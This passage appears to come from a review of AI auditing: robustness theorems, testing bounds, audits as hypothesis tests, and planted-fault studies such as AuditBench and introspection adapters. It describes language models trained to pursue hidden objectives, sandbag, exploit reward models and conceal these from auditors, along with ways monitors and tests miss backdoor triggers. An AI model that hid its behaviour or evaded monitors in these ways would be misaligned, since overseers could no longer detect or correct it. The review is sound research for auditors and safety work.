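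Auditors can use the theorem to check a developer's claim that a detector works at some distance, by comparing the claim with what the best robust classifiers achieve at half that distance. The theorem applies only to changes with a proper measure of distance. It doesn't cover distribution shifts such as a move to a new hospital, and how well detectors cope with those has to be measured.

### Robust labels and decision boundaries

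A classifier that gives different labels to different images must change its label somewhere. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) proved that this conflicts with some natural requirements for robustness. Hornischer leaves "trustworthy" undefined and assumes only four principles about it, which concern behaviours such as labelling an image as pneumonia. A model shows a behaviour robustly on an input if it shows it on every relevantly similar input.

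- *Factivity:* if a model robustly shows a behaviour on an input, it shows the behaviour on that input.
- *Robustness:* whenever a model shows a trustworthy behaviour, it shows it robustly.
- *Countermodels:* if a model doesn't show a trustworthy behaviour on some input, there is an input on which it robustly doesn't show it.
- *Moore-closure:* if a behaviour is trustworthy, it is also trustworthy that nobody can trick the model into it with a small change. On every input, in other words, the model either shows the behaviour or robustly doesn't.

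Together, these principles imply that trustworthy behaviour is trivial. If a model shows the behaviour on one of the inputs similar to a given input, it does so on all of them, so the behaviour can't have a decision boundary.

In a simple case, the principle of robustness alone forces a classifier to give every input the same label. Suppose that each input is a number from 0 to 1 and that two inputs are similar if they differ by less than 0.1. A classifier labels 0 as "healthy". If its labels are robust at every input, it must also label 0.05 as "healthy", then 0.10, and after 20 such steps, 1. A classifier that labels 0 as "healthy" and 1 as "ill" must therefore give different labels to some pair of similar inputs. The same argument works for images if a series of small, realistic changes can turn any image into any other.

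The general proof doesn't need such a series. Suppose that a model doesn't show a trustworthy behaviour on some input but does show it on a similar one, so a small change can trick it. By Moore-closure, "nobody can trick the model" is also a trustworthy behaviour, and it is absent on the first input. By the countermodels principle, it must be robustly absent on some input. On that input, the model robustly doesn't show the original behaviour, because being open to a trick requires not showing the behaviour yet. But then a small change can't trick the model there, which contradicts its being open to a trick on that input. The argument adapts Fitch's paradox, a proof in epistemology that if every truth can be known, then every truth is already known.

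Hornischer considers three definitions of robustness, and only two avoid triviality. *Uniform* robustness uses one fixed margin everywhere, like the 0.1 above. It satisfies all four principles, so it is trivial except where a gap separates the classes. If no realistic input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, for example, the chain cannot cross the gap, so the two sides can have different labels.

*Non-uniform* robustness only requires each input to have some margin of its own, however small. A classifier that labels every number above 0.5 as "ill" meets this requirement, because 0.51 has a margin of 0.01 and 0.5001 has a margin of 0.0001. The countermodels principle no longer holds under this definition. The only input where an arbitrarily small change can flip the label is exactly 0.5, and a single point is not a neighbourhood. Hornischer considers the definition too weak. A typical neural network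 that recognises stop signs would count as robust however badly it was trained, because its score changes continuously with the pixels.

*Probabilistic* robustness requires the behaviour to occur on most of the inputs that are similar to the original, with closer inputs given more weight. Suppose an auditor draws inputs evenly from within 0.1 of the original and requires 70% of them to get the same label as the original. The classifier with its boundary at 0.5 is then robust at 0.55, where 75% of nearby inputs are labelled "ill", but not at 0.52, where only 60% are. This definition can also avoid triviality by giving up the countermodels principle, although Hornischer shows this only with an example that has two possible inputs. He considers the definition a promising compromise that needs more work.

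Auditors should probably not require every label to survive every small change. They can instead report how many inputs lie close to a boundary and what share of similar inputs get the same label. Freiesleben and Grote's scheme already allows this, because the target can be overall performance, which may stay stable even if some individual labels change.

### What explanations can leave open

Hornischer also applies his theorem to explanations by replacing "the model shows this behaviour robustly" with "someone can explain why the model shows this behaviour". If the other principles hold, the countermodels principle must fail, which means that some explainable behaviour is absent on some input although nobody can explain its absence on any input.

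This result is probably less troubling than it sounds. The behaviour in the proof is "either the model gives this label, or someone can explain why it doesn't". When this behaviour is absent, the model hasn't given the label and nobody can explain why. Explaining the absence would require explaining the missing label, which is impossible by assumption. The result does not imply that a radiologist can never explain why a classifier missed a case of pneumonia. It also relies on the debatable assumption that anyone who can explain a behaviour can explain why they can explain it, and Hornischer offers the result only as an outlook.

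He suggests comparing his result with the impossibility theorems for feature attribution that Bilodeau and colleagues published in 2024. SHAP is a feature attribution method, and a small example shows how its explanation of an output can be correct and still leave an important question open. Suppose that two programs score a patient's risk from a single measurement, whose five possible values are equally common:

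| Measurement | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from program A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Score from program B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

When a model has only one feature, SHAP attributes to it the difference between the model's score and the average score. Programs A and B both have an average score of 0.4, and both give a patient with a measurement of 2 a score of 0.6, so SHAP assigns the measurement 0.2 in both. But if the measurement rises to 3, program A's score goes up and program B's goes down. An auditor who sees only the score and the attribution can't predict whether the score will rise or fall, but could find out by running the program again with a measurement of 3.

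### How rarity affects tests and alarms

Suppose that a system fails on 1 in 10,000 inputs and an auditor tests it on 3,000 independent, randomly chosen inputs. The probability that the auditor sees no failure is

(1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74.

If a system fails on 1 in 10,000 cases, about 74% of audits that run 3,000 independent tests will miss every failure, yet the system would fail around 100 times a day if it handled a million cases daily. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the auditor needs about 3 divided by the failure rate, which is 30,000 tests. If 3,000 tests produce no failures, that is good evidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, but not that it is below 1 in 10,000. The auditor usually needs more tests if they aren't independent, for example because many of the X-rays in a medical test set come from the same patients.

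Monitoring a system in use provides many more cases, but rarity causes a different problem there. Suppose that a monitor catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good outputs:

| Per 100,000 outputs | Failure rate of 1% | Failure rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 1,000 | 100 |
| Failures that the monitor flags | 900 | 90 |
| Failures that the monitor misses | 100 | 10 |
| Good outputs that the monitor flags | 4,950 | 4,995 |
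| Share of alarms that are real failures | 15.4% | 1.8% |

Suppose a monitor detects 90% of a system's failures and has a 5% false-alarm rate. If engineers make the system more robust and its failure rate drops from 1% to 0.1%, the monitor misses far fewer failures, but the number of alarms hardly changes. The person checking them has to go through about 57 alarms for each real failure instead of 6 or 7, so a more robust system can be harder to audit by alarms. To restore the original share of real alarms, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.5%. If people stop reading alarms because nearly all of them are false, the 90% detection rate no longer describes how many failures anyone notices.

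### Lower bounds for black-box testing

Failures can also be rare in testing but common in use. A developer might test a self-driving car almost entirely on dry roads and then sell it in a snowy region. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyses how badly an auditor can misjudge the risk in such cases.

Let p be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger for a failure, such as snow, and let q be the share in use. L is the difference in average loss between inputs with and without the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. An auditor draws m random test inputs, sees only the outputs and estimates the average loss in use. For any method of estimation, the average error is at least

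(qL/4)(1 − p)ᵐ

for either a safe system or an unsafe one that behaves identically whenever the trigger is absent. With probability (1 − p)ᵐ, no test contains the trigger, so the auditor gets the same results from both systems. But their true risks differ by at least qL, and no single estimate can be close to both.

For example, suppose that snow appears in 1 in 10,000 test drives but in half of all drives in use. The safe car never fails, and the unsafe car fails whenever it snows and at no other time, so their true risks are 0 and 50%. After 3,000 random test drives, any estimate of the risk will be wrong by at least 9 percentage points on average for one of the two cars.

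The mathematics is simple and convincing, but it assumes that the auditor knows nothing about conditions in use and tests only at random. A real auditor could ask where customers live and test the car in snow. It also assumes that the unsafe car shows no sign of its fault on dry roads, whereas a real car with this fault might already perform slightly worse in rain. Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds concern worst cases and don't show that typical models behave this way.

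He also considers an auditor who chooses each test after seeing the earlier results. The bound is then

(pL/4)(1 − mp).

The triggers in the proof are scattered over the possible inputs without any pattern, so every new test has the same chance p of hitting one, and the auditor can't improve it by choosing tests cleverly. But triggers without a pattern are on average as rare in use as in testing, so the error in the bound is tiny, about 0.002 percentage points for p = 1/10,000, L = 1 and 1,000 tests. The result therefore isn't evidence of a large hidden risk. Auditors can look for triggers that do have patterns, such as snow and hospital markers.

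Srivastava uses cryptography to show that a trigger can be common in use but hard for auditors to find. If only someone with a secret key can produce inputs that contain the trigger, no auditor with realistic computing power can find one by testing. The proof relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions. It also requires that the auditor cannot run the function that defines the trigger, because anyone who could run it could easily produce such inputs.

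Srivastava's last result concerns auditors who can inspect a model's internals. They use a *probe*, a program that reads the internal activity and estimates whether the trigger is present. Let s be the share of inputs with the trigger that the probe flags, and let c be the share of inputs without it that the probe correctly leaves unflagged. The probe's quality is γ = s + c − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. According to the theorem, an auditor can estimate the risk in use to within r, with a probability of error of at most η, after collecting

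m ≥ (18/(γ²r²)) ln(12/η)

inputs from testing and the same number from use. For a probe with s = 0.9 and c = 0.95, an estimate within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence would take about 55,000 of each.

This doesn't show that white-box access overcomes the limits of black-box testing, because only the white-box auditor sees inputs from actual use. Auditors who could run the system on about 740 of those inputs and grade the outputs would reach the same precision without a probe. A probe might still save effort where grading takes a lot of work.

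The proof also contains an error. To estimate the average loss on inputs with the trigger, Srivastava corrects for the probe's mistakes and claims that the corrected estimate is right on average. But the algebra in the proof shows that the estimate averages to that loss multiplied by the share of inputs that contain the trigger. The proof as written therefore doesn't establish the theorem's sample size.

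The method for estimating how common the trigger is still works. If the probe above flags 20% of inputs in use, the share that contain the trigger is about (0.20 − 0.05)/0.85, or 17.6%. This calculation requires knowing the probe's accuracy, which an auditor can measure only on inputs already known to contain or lack the trigger.

### Limits set by the evaluator

The people and programs that evaluate a model's answers have limits too. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, describes each evaluator and each model by its *partition*, which groups the inputs it can't tell apart. He uses partitions to examine what an evaluator can learn from a model's answers.

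Suppose an evaluator can tell healthy lungs from pneumonia on an X-ray but can't tell bacterial from viral pneumonia. A model that distinguishes all three can answer "pneumonia" for both types, and the evaluator will see no sign that it can do more. Now suppose another model can't distinguish viral pneumonia from healthy lungs. It has to give the same answer to both, so the evaluator will discover the weakness by testing both kinds of image.

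A passed test can therefore establish a minimum for what a model can distinguish, but never a maximum. Mahran concludes that if a developer argues from behaviour alone that a system is safe because it lacks some dangerous ability, the argument has to assume that the model isn't hiding that ability. In his theory, a more discerning evaluator can remove this limit, but trying harder to get the model to show the ability doesn't.

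The same reasoning applies when one system has several monitors. A new monitor adds information only if it distinguishes at least one pair of inputs that none of the existing monitors can distinguish. Ten monitors that all miss the same distinctions are no better than one in this respect. Two mediocre monitors may together distinguish more inputs than a single good one if they miss different distinctions.

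The theory is about what is possible in principle, so a model that can hide a distinction may never do so. The guarantee that an evaluator will find weaknesses assumes exhaustive testing, which is rarely feasible. The theory also requires a model to give the same reply whenever it receives the same input, with any random seed counted as part of the input. Being able to distinguish two inputs isn't enough for competence, since a program that copies its input can distinguish all inputs without understanding them. The theory explains why negative test results are weak evidence that an ability is missing, but it doesn't estimate how often they mislead.

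### Audits as hypothesis tests

An auditor with limited results still has to reach a verdict. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) proposes treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. It expresses a requirement as a function g of the system f, where f complies if g(f) ≤ 0. For a hospital that allows a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000, g(f) is the failure rate minus 0.001.

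The auditor starts from a *null hypothesis*, which stands unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it. The null hypothesis can be either that the system complies, g(f) ≤ 0, or that it doesn't, g(f) > 0. Cen and Alur compare this choice to a legal presumption. If the auditor presumes compliance, the auditor bears the burden of proof, and the developer has little reason to provide data. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the developer has to provide enough evidence to overturn the presumption. The auditor also chooses the acceptable probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, commonly 5%.

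The choice of presumption can decide the outcome. Suppose that the auditor runs 3,000 independent tests for the hospital and tolerates an error rate of 5%:

| Failures in 3,000 tests | If the auditor presumes compliance | If the auditor presumes non-compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system passes | The system passes |
| 1 to 6 | The system passes | The system fails |
| 7 or more | The system fails | The system fails |

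With one to six failures, the evidence isn't strong enough to overturn either presumption, so the verdict depends on which one the auditor started with. An auditor who presumes compliance would pass a system even without testing it, while one who presumes non-compliance would require about 4,750 tests before passing a system that fails once.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. According to Cen and Alur, the law calls for "statistically significant" audits without specifying the null hypothesis. This is a problem, they argue, because significance normally applies only to rejecting a null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is that a tool is unbiased, no amount of data will produce a statistically significant confirmation that it is.

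Every such test also needs assumptions about where the data come from. The calculation above assumes that the 3,000 inputs are typical of those in use, and this assumption fails for the snowy roads. Testing many requirements also makes false failures more likely. With 20 independent requirements and a 5% error rate for each, a system that meets all of them still has a 64% chance of failing at least one test. A hypothesis test shows whether a system complies but not why it fails, so it contributes to detectability but adds little to explicability.

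Ordinary hypothesis tests usually assume that the auditor fixes the number of tests in advance. In practice, auditors follow up on suspicious results and stop when they find a problem or run out of money. If they calculate a p-value after every result and stop as soon as it falls below 0.05, the chance of a false finding rises well above 5%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) presents tests that remain valid however the auditor chooses the inputs and whenever the auditor stops.

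A common way to construct such a test is to keep a running score that works like a fair bet against the null hypothesis. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the system has at most a 1% chance of failing on any input the auditor might choose. The score starts at 1. After each failure the auditor multiplies it by 5, and after each success by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. If the chance of failure is exactly 1%, the expected multiplier is

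0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1,

so the score doesn't grow on average. If the chance is lower, the score tends to shrink. The probability that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, even if the auditor keeps testing forever. For α = 5%, the auditor can reject the null hypothesis as soon as the score reaches 20, which happens after two failures in the first 7 tests or three in the first 47.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* uses two null hypotheses. The first is that the model has no failure modes, and the second is that the auditor will find one. Rejecting the first means that the system fails the audit, and rejecting the second means that it passes. If the evidence is too weak to reject either, the audit is inconclusive, which seems more honest than presuming that the system passes or fails. In one experiment, an audit of a language-model system that extracts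 information about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes showed that the system wasn't robust.

A pass under this scheme is evidence only that a particular auditor, using particular methods, won't find a failure. A more skilled auditor might still find one. The statistics also can't guarantee that the auditor sees the same answers as ordinary users. *Robust ML Auditing Using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) establishes conditions under which an auditor who already knows something about the correct answers can prevent a platform from manipulating an audit.

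## Experiments with planted faults

When an auditor finds no failures, the system may be sound or the auditor may have missed a fault. Researchers can find out how often auditors miss faults by planting some. They put a known fault into some copies of a model, leave other copies clean, and give them all to an auditor who doesn't know which are which. Then they count how many planted faults the auditor finds and how many reported problems aren't real.

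Planting faults is the most direct way to measure detectability, because the researchers know how many faults there are. A hospital that finds 12 errors in its classifier can't tell whether it has missed none or 200. Researchers also need enough copies without planted faults to measure false alarms. When Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested its own pre-release audit, it gave a human auditor and an automated assistant three models trained to sabotage work and two harmless ones. With two harmless models, the measured false-alarm rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

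### A blinded audit of stroke models

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) used records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. They trained models on the 11,749 patients who joined the trial up to March 1995 and kept the later 7,686 for testing. Each model used 25 facts recorded at enrolment, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness. They trained four types of model (a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network) to predict each of two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. All eight models had an AUC of about 0.79.

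From each clean model f, Liu and Yang made three flawed copies by adding a function δ to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted risk:

f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x).

- *Under-predicted subgroup:* δ = −1 for patients who meet two or three conditions, such as women with hemianopia (loss of half the visual field). This turns a predicted risk of 50% into 27%.
- *Reversed risk factor:* δ(x) = −2(f(x) − f(x₀)), where x₀ is the same patient with the factor set to a reference value. If drowsiness adds 1.1 to the log-odds in the clean model, it subtracts 1.1 in the flawed one.
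- *Implausible step:* δ is +1 or −1 for everyone above some age, blood pressure or delay since the stroke.

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could run calculations and query each stroke model for predictions, but it couldn't see weights, files or patient records. Its instructions were to explain the model and list its problems and any unexpected relationships. They didn't mention planted flaws, but they named the three kinds of problem and specified a reporting format. Astra audited each of the 32 models three times in separate sessions.

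Liu and Yang fixed the scoring rules before they trained any models, and a program applied the rules. A reported subgroup matched the planted one if at least half of the patients in the two groups combined belonged to both, and if the reported error was at least half the planted size. For example, two groups of 900 patients that share 600 contain 1,200 patients in total, so they would just meet the overlap requirement. A report of a reversal had to name the right factor, and a report of a step had to give the right input, direction and approximate position. The program also checked every other reported problem against the audited model.

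They stored the rules in a private repository rather than a public registry and changed seven points before the first audit. One change fixed error messages that would have revealed which layer contained the flaw. Another replaced a planted reversal because the factor it reversed had almost no effect.

| Kind of flaw | Audits that found the planted flaw | Checkable reports of this kind | Reports that failed the check | Reports with no match in the model |
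|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup | 24 of 24 | 55 | 21 (38%) | 18 (33%) |
| Reversal | 21 of 24 | 113 | 91 (81%) | 62 (55%) |
| Step | 24 of 24 | 921 | 543 (59%) | 84 (9%) |
| All | 69 of 72 (96%) | 1,089 | 655 (60%) | 164 (15%) |

The three audits of each model always agreed on whether they found the flaw, so the effective sample size for the detection rate is 24 models rather than 72 independent trials. The rate's 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%. The one flaw Astra missed was the reversal that changed scores the least, though it affected 18% of patients. Astra found another reversal that affected only 1% of patients but changed their scores much more. A flaw's rarity matters less to an auditor who can invent patients and query the model about them than to one who tests a random sample.

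The last two columns show shares of reports, not false-alarm rates. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to pass the check, which required a change of at least 0.25 in the log-odds for steps and subgroups. Astra reported about 20 problems per audit for boosted trees and explainable boosting machines, which make predictions in steps, compared with 1.5 for logistic regressions. Liu and Yang sorted the failed reports into degrees of error only after seeing the results, so the final column is less reliable than the others.

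On clean models, 21 of 24 audits listed at least one problem, so a listed problem is almost no evidence that a model has a planted flaw. The order of the list is more useful, since the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 72 audits of flawed models. On clean models, the first problem passed the check in only 6 of 24 audits. A hospital that checked only the first problem on each list would therefore have caught at least 94% of the planted flaws, with a false-alarm rate of 25%. Some of those alarms might be justified, because models trained on data from real patients can learn irregularities that nobody planted.

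These results cover part of explicability as well as detectability. A matching report identifies which patients will get wrong scores, and so predicts when the failure will recur. But the flaws came from an added function rather than bad data or a mistake in training, so the experiment couldn't test whether Astra would trace a fault to its origin.

An audit took a median of 16 minutes and 12 calls to the calculation tool. Liu and Yang don't give a price, and someone still has to check the reports. They also wrote a conventional program that found all 24 flaws, and none of its 45 reports failed the check. The comparison favors the program, because they knew the kinds of flaw and the scoring measures when they wrote it, gave it a list of established risk factors, and improved it after a trial run in which it found no planted subgroups. Still, an auditor who already knows what kind of fault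 to look for may not need a language model.

Liu and Yang repeated the audit of the two clean neural networks with access to the weights. Astra's simplified formulas then explained 95.1% of the variation in the networks' log-odds, compared with 94.7% using queries alone. Access to the weights added little to Astra's description of these small networks, but Liu and Yang didn't test whether it would help find flaws.

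Astra also described many patterns that the models had learned but that didn't hold for other patients. Of the 601 unexpected relationships it found in the clean models, only 11% held among the patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs.

### Shortcuts that the auditor doesn't suspect

Earlier experiments tested whether explanation methods such as saliency maps reveal planted shortcuts. In *Debugging tests for model explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted defects in training data, models and test inputs. Some methods could reveal a model's dependence on a shortcut, but the researchers knew in advance what the shortcut was. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanation methods reveal a shortcut the auditor doesn't already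 know about.

The researchers trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a signal to every image of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network had learned to rely on the signal, they added it to new images that the network had assigned to other classes. They classed a network as faulty if the signal switched more than 85% of its answers to the class associated with that signal, and as normal if the share was below 10% for every signal and class.

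Contaminated training data doesn't always produce a faulty network, so without this check, a researcher might blame an explanation method for missing a shortcut the network never learned.

Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps and two other types of explanation. Concept activation measures how much a network's answer depends on a concept that the user defines, such as "striped". Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced an answer. They made three comparisons:

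- For images with the signal, they checked whether a faulty network's explanation pointed to it. This represents an auditor who already suspects the shortcut.
- For images without the signal, they checked whether explanations from faulty and normal networks differed. If they don't, an auditor who has only such images gets no warning.
- For images with the signal, they checked whether a normal network's explanation also pointed to it, which would be a false alarm.

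When the researchers knew which signal to look for, saliency maps and concept activation could reveal tags and stripes, but they were less effective for blurred backgrounds. Saliency maps also sometimes highlighted a signal that the network didn't use. None of the methods reliably distinguished faulty networks from normal ones when the researchers didn't know the signal.

A study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, gave a similar result. None of the explanations helped participants to detect a faulty dog-breed classifier unless they had been told about possible shortcuts. Among those who had, only concept activation helped, and only for visible signals. (Other trials have tested explanations with doctors and lay users.)

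These methods are therefore better at confirming a suspected cause than at revealing that something is wrong. DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps similarly, to find candidate causes to test by editing images. The second comparison is demanding because a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, but a real auditor may well have no images that contain the signal.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) defends some of these methods, which according to its title "may be effective" even when the shortcut is unknown. It introduces a score for comparing different types of explanation in that situation. Adebayo and colleagues' comparison needs explanations from both faulty and normal networks, but an auditor rarely has a clean copy of the system. Even if the two sets of explanations differ clearly, someone with only the faulty network might not notice anything wrong.

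### A hidden objective in a language model

Language models are harder to audit because an unwanted behaviour can depend on almost anything in a conversation. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams of people then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had planted.

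*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Naming the objective is a stricter test than noticing odd behaviour, because an auditor has to recognise that many separate habits serve one purpose. The techniques from this work included having the model write the user's side of a conversation and continue plain text outside a conversation. Both can reveal things the model has learned not to mention in its ordinary replies.

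The result shows that skilled people can sometimes explain a concealed fault as well as detect it. However, the teams had different levels of access and auditors differ in skill, so four attempts can't show which method or type of access determined whether a team succeeded. The same people can't repeat the experiment once they know the answer, and recruiting enough new experts is difficult.

To get around this, Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced the teams with language-model agents, which can start afresh as often as researchers like. Single agents often fixated on an early hypothesis, and they found the objective in 13% of attempts. The success rate rose to 42% when another program combined many agents' findings. Tools for examining the model's internal activity and for searching its training data by meaning were key to success, and neither is available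 with black-box access. The figures may be too high, because Anthropic used the same game to develop the agents.

Anthropic also built an agent that writes tests for a behaviour someone has specified. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. The two results, 88% and the earlier 13%, aren't fairly comparable because the task and models were different. But the 88% fits the finding by Adebayo and colleagues that a fault is much easier to find when the auditor knows what to look for. A third agent searched broadly for unspecified problems and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but it also produced many suspicious conversations that a person had to review.

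### AuditBench

AuditBench is a broader test than one model with one hidden objective. It contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. For example, some always flatter the user, some invent citations about AI safety, and some subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues used two methods to plant each behaviour and two methods to train the model not to confess it. They made one model for each combination, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

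The researchers planted a behaviour by training a model either on example conversations that demonstrate it or on synthetic documents that describe it, such as reports of fictional tests. They then trained the model not to confess the behaviour, using either replies that reveal nothing or a stronger method that also penalises confessions.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It always had an ordinary chat interface and usually one additional tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and the investigation succeeded if at least one guess described the planted behaviour.

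| Tool in addition to chat | Access | Successful investigations |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Plain-text continuation, with a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Fixing the first words of a reply, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
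| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Adjusting internal activity towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The helper model generated many varied inputs and ran them all. Without the helper, the same techniques were no better than chat alone, largely because the agent used them badly or not at all. In two-thirds of the investigations where plain-text continuation was available, the agent never used it.

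Success rates varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Plain-text continuation with a helper succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of investigations of the two groups trained on documents. Its overall success rate was 58.0% and the four groups are equally large, so its average for models trained on conversations was only about 31%. The tool's format resembles that of the training documents, which probably explains much of its success.

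The value of white-box tools also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the fault in. The next table gives the average change in success, in percentage points, when the agent had one of five white-box tools as well as chat:

| How the behaviour was planted | Weaker training against confession | Stronger training against confession |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that describe it | +6.7 | −3.5 |
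| Conversations that demonstrate it | About 0 | −3.8 |

For the hardest group, which learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, the success rate averaged 22.2% across tools. No tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

These results are evidence that more access doesn't always lead to a better audit. They don't refute Casper and colleagues' argument for white-box access, because Haiku is a relatively small model and a better investigator might use the same tools more effectively. White-box tools clearly helped in some cases. The agent detected one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 investigations with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks internal activity into more interpretable features. But three other tools did better on the same model, and two of them were black-box.

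A successful investigation identifies a behaviour but doesn't explain how the model acquired it. Sheshadri and colleagues also found cases where the agent had good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent interpreted it as flattery. In another case, a sparse autoencoder highlighted features related to programming tests, but the agent didn't work out that the model was writing code that passed only the given tests. Adjusting models towards honesty caused the opposite problem, because the models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

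### Models that report their own behaviour

Another approach is to train models to describe what they have learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of versions of one model. They then trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, that makes each version describe its own behaviour. Auditors can attach the adapter to a new version of the same original model and ask that version to describe its behaviour.

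AuditBench's investigator succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for plain-text continuation with a helper, so the adapter's lead may be six points or only one. Unlike plain-text continuation, the adapter needs access to the model's weights and has to be trained on a collection of models with known faults.

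Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on a replica of Marks and colleagues' model. The replica's outputs revealed 16 of 52 biased behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it, but they never included a statement that the model was trying to please reward models. An auditor using the adapter would have discovered many biased behaviours without learning what connected them. Three of the four human teams had found that connection.

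The adapter also gave a weak signal of deliberate underperformance. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to perform badly on purpose, and ten detection methods failed to identify them reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of these models' responses mentioned something like deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't do this. If half of the models under suspicion were underperforming on purpose, a response that mentioned it would be correct about two times out of three. The responses didn't explain the fault, because they didn't correctly describe the specific behaviour.

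Errors in self-reports can be consistent. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that introspection adapters missed some of seven planted behaviours completely and repeatedly reported other behaviours instead. An auditor who repeated the question would therefore become more confident in the wrong answer. Their own adapter detected all seven and roughly halved the rate of invented reports, but it requires the developer's fine-tuning data (the data used to train the model further for a particular purpose). Seven behaviours are also too few to establish a general detection rate.

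### Counting wrong accusations

All 56 AuditBench models have a planted behaviour, and a successful investigation can include nine wrong guesses. Its success rates therefore don't show how often the same agent would accuse a sound model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) measures this for agents that look for harmful fine-tuning. The agents could inspect the training data and query the model, and then gave it a score for suspicion. The table shows how much harmful fine-tuning they detected at three false-alarm rates:

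| False-alarm rate | Detection by a single agent | Detection after combining several audits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.6% | 49.4% |
| 1% | 20.3% | 50.7% |
| 5% | 40.4% | 55.8% |

A single agent looks fairly useful at a false-alarm rate of 5% but almost useless at 0%. Combining audits helps most when false alarms are least acceptable, perhaps because it reduces the effect of one agent fixating on a few examples. The 0% rate was measured on a limited number of harmless models, so the true rate may be higher. The figures measure only detection, since a model can get a high suspicion score even if the agent misunderstands what is wrong with it.

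False reports are difficult to count in experiments on language models because the original model may already have faults. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove such faults before planting theirs. If an agent reports a real problem that nobody planted, AuditBench counts it as a wrong guess. Checking each report against the model, as Liu and Yang did, would be more careful, but a jump in predicted risk is easier to check than a claim that a chatbot is subtly manipulative.

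### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Planted faults can be unusually easy to find. Researchers often create them with a short burst of training on one topic, which can leave recognisable traces inside a model. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that an auditor could often discover a false fact planted through synthetic documents by asking the model whether it had any "surprising beliefs". The question worked because the training documents described the fact as surprising. The same question would be little help in finding a false belief that a model had picked up from ordinary web pages.

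Shenoy and colleagues found more direct evidence that the history of a fault matters. For two AuditBench behaviours, 22% and 26% of responses described the behaviour when models acquired it after the researchers had trained the adapter, compared with only 8% and 10% when models had it from the start. A fault already in the original model may therefore be much harder for an adapter to reveal than one added later by fine-tuning.

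Planted faults can also be unusually hard to find. Many of the AuditBench models were trained to resist questions about their behaviour, whereas a classifier that depends on a hospital marker has not been trained to hide that dependence. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which of their four training combinations best represents future models. An audit method that succeeds on all four is safer to rely on than one whose higher average comes mostly from the easiest group.

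Researchers can also test a method on natural faults that others have already found. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, did this with a method based on how easily a model learns a behaviour. They fine-tune it on obvious examples of a suspected behaviour but change only a small, random share p of the trainable weights. If the model already has a hidden tendency towards the behaviour, a small share should be enough. They measure

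R(p) = (behaviour score after changing a share p of the weights) / (behaviour score after changing all of them).

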